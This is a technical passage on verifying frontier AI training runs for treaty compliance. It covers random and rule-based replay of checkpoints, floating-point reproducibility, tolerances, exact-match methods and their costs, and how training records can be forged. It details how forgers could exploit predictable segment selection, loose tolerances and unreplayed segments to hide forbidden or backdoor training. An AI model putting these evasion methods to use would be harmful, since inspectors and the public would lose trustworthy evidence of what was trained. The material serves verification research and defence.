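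One test of this rule used a forged record made by joining two genuine ones. The first part recorded a new model being trained from a random start, and the second recorded one more epoch of training on a finished image classifier, which played the role of the stolen model. Only the step between the two parts was false. That step changed the weights far more than any honest update did, so an inspector who checked the single largest update in each of the 200 epochs would have found it. Checking 200 random steps would have found it with a probability of only 1 in 390.

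Random draws have an advantage against a developer who knows the selection rule, because the developer can't predict which segments the inspector will replay if the random numbers are generated after it hands over its record. With a fixed rule, the developer can apply the rule to its own record in advance and keep changing the record until the rule selects none of the false segments. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the inspector checks the five largest updates in each epoch. The developer makes five genuine updates with a very high learning rate, which fill the list and replay correctly, so the inspector never checks the false step. Jia and colleagues suggest checking more updates, adding some random ones, or testing the model's performance at intervals, since such large updates would probably damage it.

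An inspector should use both methods because they catch different things. Random replays give every segment a chance of being checked, while a search for sudden jumps may reveal a join that random replays would almost certainly miss. Measuring the jumps requires only subtraction, so it is one of the tests needing little computation that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to run on every segment.

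The rule makes secrecy harder to protect because someone has to compare all the checkpoints to find the largest changes. In the 2021 procedure, the trainer sent the inspector every checkpoint, encrypted so that the inspector could decrypt it. Under a treaty, the developer would have to load the whole 12-petabyte archive onto the trusted cluster, whereas replaying 29 randomly chosen segments would need at most 58 checkpoints, or about 0.7 petabytes.

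The replays also expose training data, and the amount depends on how often the run reuses it. Jia and colleagues calculate that an inspector who replays $n$ of the $S$ steps in each of $E$ epochs needs an expected share of $1-(1-n/S)^E$ of the dataset. In their image experiments, with 390 steps per epoch and 200 epochs, replaying one step per epoch repeats 0.26 per cent of the run but uses 40 per cent of the images. In a run that goes through its data only once, replaying 29 of 1,000 segments exposes 2.9 per cent of the data.

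### The SciCheck experiment

*SciCheck* tests the detection formula on real training runs, though with very small models. Its design combines replay with a statistical check that needs no checkpoints. The scientist whose work is under review records statistics at every step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. A second scientist trains a separate model by the same published plan and uses its statistics as a reference for honest training. The second scientist compares the two sets of statistics, then replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

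The experiment used three kinds of model: a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs, and a network that compresses and restores images of handwritten digits. Each came in three sizes, from about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, and two further sets, which changed only how the second scientist trained, brought the total to 2,700. Some runs were honest. In others, the simulated cheat reversed the sign of some gradient entries, trained on false labels or corrupted images, or stopped early and invented the rest of the record. Depending on the kind of cheating, it affected 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the gradient entries, the training examples or the run.

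One of the statistics, the effective signal, works well against reversed signs. It compares the average gradient entry $\bar g$ with the spread $\sigma$ of the entries:

$$\eta=\frac{\bar g^2}{\bar g^2+\sigma^2}$$

The denominator is the average of the squared entries, so changing signs doesn't affect it. Reversing a share $s$ of the signs shrinks the average entry to about $1-2s$ times its old value, so $\eta$ falls to about $(1-2s)^2$ times its old value. With 10 per cent of the signs reversed, $\eta$ falls to 64 per cent, and with 30 per cent reversed, to 16 per cent. The second scientist rejected runs whose effective signal was below 40 per cent of the reference. This caught every run with 30 or 50 per cent of the signs reversed. With 10 per cent reversed, it caught 29 per cent of the picture classifiers and none of the physics or digit models.

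None of the three detectors tested could use the statistics to tell invented records from honest ones. The cheat had copied statistics from the last genuine epoch and added a little noise. Given one invented and one honest run, each detector rated the invented one as more unusual at most 56 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Because the scientist under review reports the statistics, a cheat could also submit those of a separate honest run.

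The replays caught all the runs with reversed signs or corrupted data, because these changes affected every step. For invented records, the results were close to what the formula predicted.

| Share of the run invented | Runs expected to pass ten replays | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49 per cent, comes from the picture classifier, where 22 of 45 cheats passed. In 21 of these cases, the ten draws happened to miss every invented segment. The other case broke the assumption that a replay always exposes a false segment. One draw hit the segment in which training had stopped, after 35 of its 50 steps. The replay ended some distance from the declared weights but within the tolerance, which was wide because the chip did not repeat the picture classifier's calculations exactly.

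The two checks together rejected no honest physics or digit models, but 4.4 per cent of honest picture classifiers. The replays alone rejected 3 per cent. The statistics added almost nothing to the replays for the attacks tested, and they took up most of the computing time. Checking one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again, mainly because the second scientist had to train a reference model. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds.

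A reference run is not feasible for a frontier model because the inspector would need a cluster like the developer's. Only the replays could be used at that scale, and the experiment is weak evidence of how well they would work. A model with a trillion parameters is two million times larger than the largest one tested, and it trains on thousands of chips instead of one. The experiment also did not test false segments built to survive a replay. The detection formula is arithmetic, so it holds at any model size, but the experiment cannot show whether a false segment of a frontier run would fail its replay.

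*SciCheck* allows the scientist to delete undrawn checkpoints during training, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 according to the experiment's figures. However, the scientist then learns after each epoch which of that epoch's segments the second scientist has drawn, and the total number of draws is fixed at ten. If all ten are drawn before the run ends, the scientist knows that nobody will check the remaining segments and can invent them without being caught.

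The inspector can avoid this by drawing segments only after the whole run is over, but the developer then has to keep every checkpoint until the end. *SciCheck* suggests drawing each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that past draws reveal nothing about later ones. In the running example, a probability of 3 per cent leads to 30 replays on average and gives a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of 100 false segments. If the developer committed to 40 segments at a time and deleted the checkpoints for those not drawn, it would need about 1.2 petabytes of storage instead of 12, but the inspector could not later replay a segment that was not drawn.

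## Re-running a segment and deciding whether it matches

When the trusted cluster re-runs a segment, the resulting weights often differ slightly from the declared checkpoint, even if the developer was honest. An agreement can either accept differences within a set tolerance or require bitwise reproducibility, so that honest results match exactly. A tolerance places almost no burden on the developer, but it lets a forger make small deviations undetected. Exact matching prevents this but slows training, and estimates of the slowdown vary widely.

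### Why honest repetitions differ

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. The order of a sum can therefore change its result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;=\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

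Real formats keep about seven decimal digits in 32 bits, and between two and three in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training.

A training step consists mostly of matrix multiplications, in which each output number is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products. An AI chip divides each sum among many circuits working at the same time. The order in which it combines their results depends on the chip, the kernel, the batch size and the parallel layout.

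The chip's circuits fix the order of addition at the lowest level. Nvidia's A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total at once (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Other generations of chip group the products differently, and software cannot change the grouping.

Above that level, the result depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, and some software tries several settings and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three types of Nvidia chip for nine sizes of matrix. The search gave the same settings on all three types for only three of the nine sizes. Repeating it on a single chip gave different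 settings for one size, because the fastest candidates were almost equally fast.

Batch size can affect the results because it changes the shape of the matrices, and the library picks a kernel to suit the shape. When Cankaya added other texts to a batch, the results for the original text usually changed. The content of the added texts made no difference.

The parallel layout affects sums that span several chips. In a typical training run, each chip computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the cluster adds up these gradients. Nvidia's standard communication software sets the order of addition to suit the cluster. Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device and came within about one part in 100 billion of the cluster's result, but did not match it exactly. Some ways of dividing the work do not change the result. Cankaya spread a model's layers over one, two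 and four chips and got identical results, because the chips only passed finished numbers to each other.

Cooper and colleagues measured the combined effect of chip and kernel by running seven test multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic with Nvidia's library on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None gave the same bits on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99 per cent of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale.

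Donaghy and colleagues describe several other differences that don't come from the order in which numbers are added. To calculate $a \times b + c$, a chip can round once at the end or once after each operation. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia chips normally keep them. To calculate an average, an ordinary processor divides, while an Nvidia chip multiplies by the reciprocal, which can change the last digit.

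All these causes are repeatable, so the same chip type, software and layout give the same bits again. Cankaya confirmed this by running several language models under fixed conditions, including on different physical cards of the same type at two cloud companies. The only unpredictable cause he found was atomic addition, in which many circuits add to one shared total in whatever order they finish. It made one compressed version of Qwen 3 8B give different outputs from run to run, and using a different kernel for the same compressed format removed the problem. Atomic addition is a greater concern in training. Cankaya found it in some of the gradient calculations in FlashAttention-3, a set of kernels for the attention layers of language models.

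If the record omits an input, the resulting mismatch can look like a hardware difference. Cooper and colleagues tested a model whose instructions automatically included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of the prompts gave different outputs on different chips, and the differences disappeared once they fixed the date. An inspector should therefore check that both runs used identical inputs before attributing a mismatch to rounding.

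### How the differences grow

A small difference in one weight slightly changes the next gradient, which changes many other weights in the step after that. Jia and colleagues describe this by adding a random error $z_t$ to the training step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \cdot \nabla \hat{L}_t + z_t$$

If the errors at each step were independent and did not affect later steps, they would partly cancel. Errors of typical size $u$ would add up to about $10u$ after 100 steps, since the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. But training can also amplify an existing difference, and short segments limit how much it grows. A difference that grew by 1 per cent per step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

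Jia and colleagues measured the growth on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, trained for 78,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They repeated the training with the same starting weights, data order and settings. For comparison, they also trained pairs of models with different starting weights and data orders. The table gives the differences between honest repetitions as a share of the difference between two of these unrelated models.

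| What they repeated | Total distance between the weights | Largest difference in any one weight |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each from its recorded start | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.769 |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 0.569 | 0.307 |

After 78,000 steps, an honest repetition was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. PyTorch, a widely used training library, has optional deterministic settings that avoid some unpredictable kernels. These settings roughly halved the distance but slowed training considerably and lowered the model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. On a larger classifier, ResNet-50, they did not reduce the distance at all. Saving a checkpoint once per epoch, every 390 steps, worked better than these settings on the small classifier and did not slow training.

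These figures come from 2021 software and a model far smaller than today's language models, so an inspector cannot use them to set the tolerance for a frontier run.

### Setting a tolerance

The trusted cluster can measure the distance between the replayed weights $W'$ and the declared weights $W$ by squaring the difference in each weight, adding the squares and taking the root. The segment matches if

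$$d(W', W) = \sqrt{\sum_j (w'_j - w_j)^2} \;\leq\; \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance. To find a suitable value, Jia and colleagues repeat honest segments and note the largest distance that occurs, $\varepsilon_{\max}$. They also measure the distance $d_{\text{ref}}$ between two unrelated models, and choose $\delta$ so that

$$\varepsilon_{\max} < \delta < d_{\text{ref}}$$

In the experiment, the gap between the two limits was wide for single steps but almost disappeared over the whole run. The right value depends on the model, the hardware, the settings and the segment length, so the two sides would have to calibrate it for each run.

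Setting $\delta$ at the upper limit suits an ownership dispute, where the question is whether a model came from a particular run or an independent one. That is much too loose for a treaty, because adding a few forbidden examples to a genuine run produces weights far closer to the declared ones than an unrelated model's would be. A treaty should therefore set $\delta$ only slightly above the honest error.

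As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues also suggest setting $\delta$ to the average size of a few ordinary updates. For a segment of one step, that could accept a record in which the step never happened. Even a tolerance based on honest errors can let a large change through if it limits only the total distance. Suppose rounding changes each of a trillion weights by about $u$. The total distance is then $u$ times the square root of a trillion, or one million $u$. A developer whose other weights all matched exactly could change one weight by a million times the usual rounding error and still pass. The inspector should therefore also limit the largest difference in any single weight.

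Donaghy and colleagues argue that approximate checks may miss a backdoor, because a developer may need only a few training examples to plant one. Researchers have since built false records that exploit the tolerance of the 2021 scheme.

A tight tolerance can cause false alarms on honest runs, and more replays make this more likely. If 1 per cent of honest replays exceed the tolerance, 25 per cent of honest runs will have at least one false alarm in 29 replays, and 95 per cent will have at least one in 299. To limit false alarms to 1 per cent of honest runs with 29 replays, only about one honest replay in 2,900 may exceed the tolerance.

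Estimating such a rare event takes thousands of honest repetitions. In the running example, the small trusted cluster needs nine days for one segment and 2.2 hours for a single step, so even 3,000 repetitions of single steps would take about nine months. The inspector would have to estimate the tail of the distribution from fewer tests and add a safety margin, which again makes forgery easier. Repeating a failed segment would not always clear an honest developer either, because every repetition may fail in the same way if the trusted cluster uses a different kernel from the original run.

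Calibration also gives a dishonest developer an incentive to make its runs vary more. Only the developer has a full-size cluster on which to measure how much honest runs vary. It could choose kernels with atomic addition and truthfully report that its runs are hard to repeat. An agreement that relies on a tolerance should at least rule out avoidable sources of variation.

### Fixing the order of every sum

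Exact matching avoids the problem of choosing a tolerance. It also lets the inspector compare hashes instead of weights, which helps keep the weights secret.

Donaghy and colleagues use "determinism" to mean getting the same bits on the same machine and "reproducibility" to mean getting them on different kinds of hardware. Determinism is easier to achieve. Hatta cites PyTorch's guidance that developers can make training repeatable on one platform and software release by managing the random seeds and using deterministic settings. Hatta also cites earlier research that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model by recording and replaying the random choices in training and modifying the software that behaved unpredictably.

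*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library of operations that always add numbers in the same order, even on different hardware. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can compute different output numbers at the same time, since they do not affect each other. RepOps adds the products for each output number one after another in a fixed order. This leaves some circuits idle, especially when the matrices are small.

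The slowdown from RepOps varied with the model and chip. A language model with about one billion parameters took 67 per cent longer to train on an A100, and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, took 312 per cent longer on the A100. The first version of RepOps worked only with 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, whereas frontier developers use shorter number formats and thousands of chips.

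Cooper and colleagues used a similar method to make language models give the same outputs on different chips. Their kernels gave identical bits on all three chip types for the seven test multiplications. The kernels ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method that made differences in the output rare but didn't eliminate them. But they avoid the chip's specialised matrix circuits, which are its fastest. This slows text generation only a little, because the chip spends much of that time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. It would probably slow training far more, because the chip processes large batches and the speed of arithmetic matters more.

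### Tracing a mismatch to one operation

When exact matching fails, the two sides can find out where their calculations first diverged. Arun and colleagues designed a procedure for this, called Verde, for a customer who pays several companies to train the same model. If two companies return different weights, a referee with little computing power decides which one is wrong. The procedure identifies the honest company as long as there is one, but it may accept a false result if all of them cheated.

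Suppose the run has 100,000 steps and each company recorded the hash of a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The referee compares the two lists and finds the first hash that differs, which narrows the dispute to 1,000 steps. Both companies repeat these steps and record a hash every ten steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the companies repeat the ten steps leading up to it, recording a hash after each. Comparing these hashes narrows the dispute to a single step. Each company has repeated only 1,010 steps, about 1 per cent of the run.

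A training step is a long series of operations, such as multiplications and additions. Both companies repeat the disputed step and send the referee a hash of each operation's type, inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation where the hashes differ. If the companies disagree about the type of operation, the referee checks the agreed model design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation, all of which the companies have already fixed with hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee carries out that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about one hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

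In a treaty check, the developer and the trusted cluster could take the place of the two companies, though both would still need exact arithmetic. The procedure would help distinguish innocent mistakes from suspicious ones. If the first difference is in the sum of gradients from different chips, the developer may have recorded its layout wrongly. If it is in the training examples, the mismatch is more suspicious.

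### Rounding logs and emulation

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes a way to get identical results without fixing the order of every sum. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the developer does each operation with extra digits, for instance in 64 bits, and then rounds the result to 32 bits. Small differences usually affect only the extra digits and disappear in the rounding.

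Small differences between chips' calculations can still matter when a result lies almost exactly between two possible rounded values. Suppose results are rounded to three decimal places. The developer's chip calculates 1.2345001, which rounds up to 1.235, while the trusted cluster calculates 1.2344999, which rounds down to 1.234. To prevent this mismatch, the developer logs which way it rounded such borderline results, and the trusted cluster rounds them the same way.

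For GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the log took up 18 megabytes per step, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. If the log grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need 12 gigabytes per step. Over 100,000 steps, the log would total 1.2 petabytes, a tenth of the size of the checkpoint archive in the running example.

Arun and colleagues, who offer a competing method, object that the extra digits may not be enough to compensate for hardware differences. They also argue that the method loses its appeal when developers train in short number formats to save time and memory. This second objection is fair for frontier models, although the 2025 version of RepOps did not support such formats either.

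Cankaya instead imitated the developer's chip in software. His emulator runs on ordinary processors and copies every rounding decision of several Nvidia chips, including the order in which their circuits add numbers. For some functions, such as exponentials, he recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a four-gigabyte table. He tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers. In one test of an attention layer on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched exactly.

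With this method, the developer can use its normal, fast kernels as long as they avoid atomic addition. It only has to log the batch sizes in addition to the hardware and software details already in its record. The inspector doesn't need the same chips. A match also supports what the developer declared about its hardware and software, because a different setup would usually leave different rounding errors.

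The demonstration covered only inference, in which a finished model produces outputs. Training also requires gradients and sums across many chips, which the emulator does not yet include. Emulation is also slow. In the running example, each step processes 200 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations per step if every parameter is active. At the speed Cankaya assumes for a large server processor, and with emulation ten times slower than ordinary arithmetic, one processor would need about 23 years for a single step, and a thousand would need nearly nine days. Emulation could therefore be more useful for recalculating one disputed operation than for replaying whole segments.

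### Open-1B

The most complete public example of exact replay is Open-1B, a model Gensyn released in 2026. Training it on 400 billion tokens took 27.8 days on 48 H100 chips. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a program for checking them. The program runs on Nvidia and Apple chips and on ordinary processors.

One computer can repeat a step that originally ran on 48 chips by doing their work in turn. During most of the run, a step covered 4.7 million tokens, and each chip processed six small batches. The computer calculates the gradients for the first chip's six batches, adds them together and moves on to the second chip. It adds the gradients of the eight chips in each machine in numerical order. It then combines the totals of the six machines in pairs, in the order the cluster used. Finally, it updates the weights and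 compares their hash with the published one.

Gensyn had to redesign parts of the training software to make this possible. The original cluster used a custom communication routine that moved all the gradients to the right chips before adding them in a fixed order. One calculation in the attention layers used 64-bit integers, because adding integers gives the same result in any order. To calculate averages, all machines multiplied by a precomputed reciprocal instead of dividing.

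At the speed Gensyn measured on eight H100s, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat one step and 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. A home computer would take longer. To check a step just before a checkpoint, an auditor has to repeat nearly 100 steps from the previous checkpoint, which would take a single H100 about a day. Donaghy and colleagues therefore suggest that many volunteers check different steps.

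The exact method made training much slower. On 48 chips with the same model design, ordinary PyTorch processed 1.136 million tokens per second, while Gensyn's software without hashing processed 217,500. Training took 5.2 times as long, which Donaghy and colleagues summarise as about five times. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the speed fell to 169,400 tokens per second, and training took 6.7 times as long as with ordinary PyTorch.

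Gensyn limited the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, whereas the PyTorch version used BF16. When both versions used BF16, exact training took 8.8 times as long on 48 chips, even without hashes. Using 8-bit numbers also made the model's final loss about 0.2 higher than that of the PyTorch version. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. That gap is weak evidence about exact training, because OLMo 2 1B had trained on ten times as many tokens.

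The RepOps library is still proprietary, which would be a problem under a treaty. If the developer and the trusted cluster both used a library with the same hidden flaw, their hashes would still match, so the inspector would need to examine the library's source code.

### What exact matching would cost at the frontier

A fivefold slowdown would rule out exact matching for frontier training. In the running example, a 90-day run would take more than 15 months, and a $100 million run would cost over $500 million. But two AI companies have reported much lower overhead for more limited guarantees.

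The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a library of deterministic kernels in its 2026 technical report on its V4 models. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims in the report that the library as a whole adds minimal overhead. He also cites the report as evidence that frontier developers already prefer deterministic methods in training, because these make runs more stable and easier to repeat. In 2025, the American company Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that give the same output whatever the batch size but reduce throughput by about 20 per cent.

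| Method | What stays the same | Tested on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | Every training step on Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | Training on 48 chips | 5.2 times as long, or 6.7 with hashes |
| RepOps in 2025 | Every training step on different Nvidia chips | Training on one chip | 1.7 times as long on an A100, 4.7 on a T4 |
| Rounding log | Every training step on different chips | Training of GPT-2 | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
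| Thinking Machines Lab | Outputs at any batch size on one type of chip | Inference | About 20 per cent lower throughput |
| DeepSeek V4 | Repeated runs, and outputs at any batch size | DeepSeek's own kernel library | "Minimal", by its own account |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Even the two sets of results for RepOps use different baselines. In 2025, Arun and colleagues compared it with ordinary 32-bit training, which is itself slow, while the Open-1B comparison used ordinary BF16 training with well-optimised software.

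A treaty would need only part of what Open-1B offers. The trusted cluster can use the same type of chip as the developer, so the results don't have to match on an Apple laptop. But the trusted cluster will be much smaller than the developer's, so it has to repeat the sums in the larger cluster's order, as Gensyn's program does. In the main part of the Open-1B run, a step took 28 seconds, including about six for hashing and 2.6 for adding gradients between machines. Calculations within the chips took nearly all the rest, because RepOps gives up speed there to get the same bits on very different hardware. PyTorch completed an entire step in about four seconds. The fivefold figure therefore probably overstates what a treaty would require.

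The low estimates have weaknesses too. The Thinking Machines Lab figure is for inference, and DeepSeek was assessing its own software. Neither shows that a small cluster can exactly repeat a training step from a cluster of thousands of chips. The slowdown from fixed-order communication may also grow with cluster size. On Gensyn's slow network, one fixed-order sum took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard method with two machines and 3.54 times as long with six. Part of that increase came from extra exchanges, which were needed because six is not a power of two.

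The engineering time required is harder to measure. A developer may change kernels, libraries and data software many times during a long project, and any change could alter the bits. Cankaya found that moving between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. One view is that a developer would have to freeze all its software for the whole run or retest after every change. Gensyn's experience partly supports this. When a fault in its 8-bit attention kernel made the gradients grow during an earlier run, the repair also had to give the same results on all supported hardware.

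Freezing everything for the whole run is stricter than necessary. Each segment starts from its own checkpoint, so a developer can install a new kernel between two segments if it records the change and keeps the old version. The trusted cluster would then need a working copy of every version used in the run, and each new kernel would still have to pass a test for repeatability.

Kernels that give the same result at any batch size also have a disadvantage. Cankaya points out that inspectors can no longer tell from the outputs how many items the chip processed together, so a developer could add undeclared work to a batch. He suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on batch size, with the developer recording the size each time. That would preserve the evidence of batch size and let developers use ordinary, faster kernels. His results concern inference, but they would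 also apply to the text a model writes during reinforcement learning.

The main uncertainty is whether a much smaller cluster can exactly reproduce a step of a frontier training run. A developer could test this cheaply before any agreement exists. It could save the state of an ordinary frontier run before and after one step, record the layout and software, and repeat the step on a cluster one hundredth the size. If the hashes of the two resulting states differed, the developer could use the Verde procedure to find which operation to repair first.

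## How records can be forged and what defends against it

When a segment replays correctly, the inspector knows that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. The developer may still have trained the model differently and built the record afterwards to pass the check. Researchers have forged records for the original proof-of-learning scheme, and nobody has proved that the later defences would stop a developer with a state's resources.

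### Four kinds of forgery

Jia and colleagues named four kinds of spoof with ownership disputes in mind. Each has a different meaning under a treaty.

| Kind of spoof | What the forger presents | What it would mean under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | An exact copy of the true record | The developer claims another developer's genuine run as its own, to account for chips that were busy with something else |
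| Stochastic | A different record that is valid at every step and ends at the same weights | The declared data really would produce the model, but the developer used other data |
| Structurally correct | A record with false steps that passes the check anyway | The developer hides forbidden training in segments that the inspector does not replay, or within the tolerance |
| Distillation-based | A valid record for a slightly different model that performs equally well | The developer declares a harmless stand-in and uses the other model |

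An inspector cannot recognise a copied record by comparing commitments, because the secret random values give identical files different hashes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, which describes a system for paying people to train models. They calculate the random seed of a run partly from the trainer's identity, so the order of the data shows whose run it was. The inspector can expose a stand-in more easily, by comparing the hash of the model in use with the hash at the end of the record, as long as the developer also records any compression it applied before deployment.

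A stochastic spoof would be the most serious forgery, because even an exact replay of the whole run would not reveal it. The inspector would need other evidence, such as when the commitments arrived.

### What the attacks of 2021 and 2022 established

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a forger could find training data to fit invented checkpoints with significantly less computing than honest training. Jia and colleagues had assumed that finding such data was impractical. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger could exploit both the fixed tolerance and the predictable choice of segments. This took far less computing than honest training, and in one case almost none.

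All seven inventors of the original scheme co-wrote the 2022 paper, which gives weight to its criticism. It also corrected the earlier attack paper. Fang and colleagues could not get one of the 2021 attacks to work, and found that another worked only with widely spaced checkpoints and a generous tolerance, both of which the inspector should control.

These successful forgeries contained false steps. Fang and colleagues also looked for stochastic spoofs in experiments with small image classifiers and found none. They started from new random weights and found that no example in the training set would move the model closer to the target weights, either at the start or after 200 epochs of training. When they generated artificial data instead, progress towards the target often made the ordinary training loss worse. They concluded that there is probably no method yet for making such spoofs with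 little compute, but warned that advances in the theory of training could lead to one.

Later work has repaired parts of the scheme. *SciCheck* picks its segments at random, so a forger cannot predict them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, say that their combined defences stop every attack published by then. However, *PoLO* (2025), which proposes a different way to prove ownership, argues that recent ownership schemes based on logging and replaying are still vulnerable to forgery and have high costs and poor privacy.

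A complete fix would need a proof that forging takes a lot of computation, and Fang and colleagues argue that such a proof is not currently possible. It would have to show that knowing the final weights does not help anyone find a path to them that takes less computation. This is false for simple models with one best solution, since every run ends at the same weights, and nobody knows whether it is true for deep networks.

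### Why a treaty asks for more

Fang and colleagues tested a forger who knew only the run's final weights and dataset. A developer under a treaty has every checkpoint, so it can leave nearly all of the record as it was and replace only the part that breaks the rules, starting and ending at genuine checkpoints of the same run. Fang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had studied how to reconstruct updates between two known points of one run. Their failure to find a stochastic spoof from an unrelated starting point is therefore weak evidence about what a developer could do.

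Shavit defined a proof of training transcript by three requirements: an honest record passes with high probability, the check takes no more than a stated amount of time, and no forger can reliably get a substantially different record accepted without using at least a stated amount of computation. A record is substantially different if the forger has added or removed more than a set number of training examples, or has changed the settings by more than a set amount.

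The definition leaves three quantities for an agreement to set. The first is how often a forgery that takes little compute must fail. If a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, a scheme can miss up to nine in ten of these forgeries. The second is the smallest difference in training data that counts. A limit of a million examples would suit a ban on training with a large forbidden dataset, but a developer could plant a backdoor with far fewer.

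The third is the cost of forging. Shavit gives the example of a developer willing to pay twice the cost of the run to escape detection, so making forging as expensive as training would not be enough. But there is little point in making forging cost more than building a secret data centre and training the forbidden model there, because a developer would then choose the data centre.

In Shavit's plan, each chip stores a hash of only the portion of the weights in its memory, so a forger could try to match that portion and invent the rest of the model. Shavit's intuition, which he does not prove, is that this would probably be about as hard as forging the whole record. The invented layers would need a believable training history of their own and would have to pass the right signals to the genuine layers.

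### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

Jia and colleagues used a statistical test to check that the starting weights looked random. According to Choi and colleagues, such tests are loose enough for a forger to choose a convenient start and still pass. Producing the starting weights from a short seed, with a generator that both sides know, prevents this because the inspector can recompute them. It also prevents a developer from splitting one long run into several short ones to stay below a computing limit, since each short run would have to start from fresh random weights.

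Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ means joining the hashes end to end. The developer picks $s_{\text{rand}}$, a 32-bit number, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed $s$ determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later changes one character in one example, the starting weights and data order change completely and no longer fit the checkpoints.

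To forge a record with other data, a developer would need a seed whose honest training run ends at the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this is practically impossible. Swapping units within a layer of a network, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs. A layer of 1,000 units therefore has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. The argument assumes that these arrangements lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues leave unproven. An experiment by Fang and colleagues supports this assumption for small models. Classifiers trained on the same data from different seeds ended up 71.5 apart on average, while a single model's weights had a total length of 55.5.

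The developer can still try billions of values of $s_{\text{rand}}$ in private and pick an order it likes, for instance one that puts certain examples at the end of the run. A jointly generated seed would prevent this.

The fixed order, like any early commitment to the data, stops the developer from inventing examples to suit the current weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also binds the trainer to its data beforehand, in response to the weaknesses of proof-of-learning. A fixed order can still work for data that arrives in stages if each new batch gets its own seed and is large enough to have too many possible orders to search. Ten examples have only 3.6 million possible orders, which a computer can search in moments, while 30 have more than $10^{32}$.

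Neither measure prevents the developer from starting correctly and then training on undeclared examples between the declared ones. Only replaying an affected segment or testing the checkpoints themselves could reveal this. The method of Choi and colleagues also does not cover reinforcement learning.

### Approved code and secret tests

A forged record may need unusual code or settings to make its false steps look valid. For example, Fang and colleagues point out that training code that refers to the final weights would reveal a forgery, because an honest developer cannot know those weights before the run ends. An agreement could therefore approve certain training programs and set permitted ranges for values such as the learning rate. The trusted cluster would compare the hash of the developer's program with that of the approved version.

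Requiring developers to use approved code would work best for the basic parts of a training program, which change slowly. Frontier developers regularly invent new training methods and keep them secret, so they would object to submitting each one for approval. Approved code can also process forbidden data, and the developer may have run it with settings other than those it declared. For example, Choi and colleagues describe a developer temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported, which would make a suspiciously large change in the weights look normal. Replaying that segment would expose the false setting, but inspecting the declared code would not.

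Shavit expects secret tests to provide some protection against forgery. The developer has to commit to its record without knowing how the inspector will examine it, so it may decide that forging the record is too risky. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Zhao and colleagues argue that public tests lose their value because forgers who know what counts as suspicious design records that avoid it.

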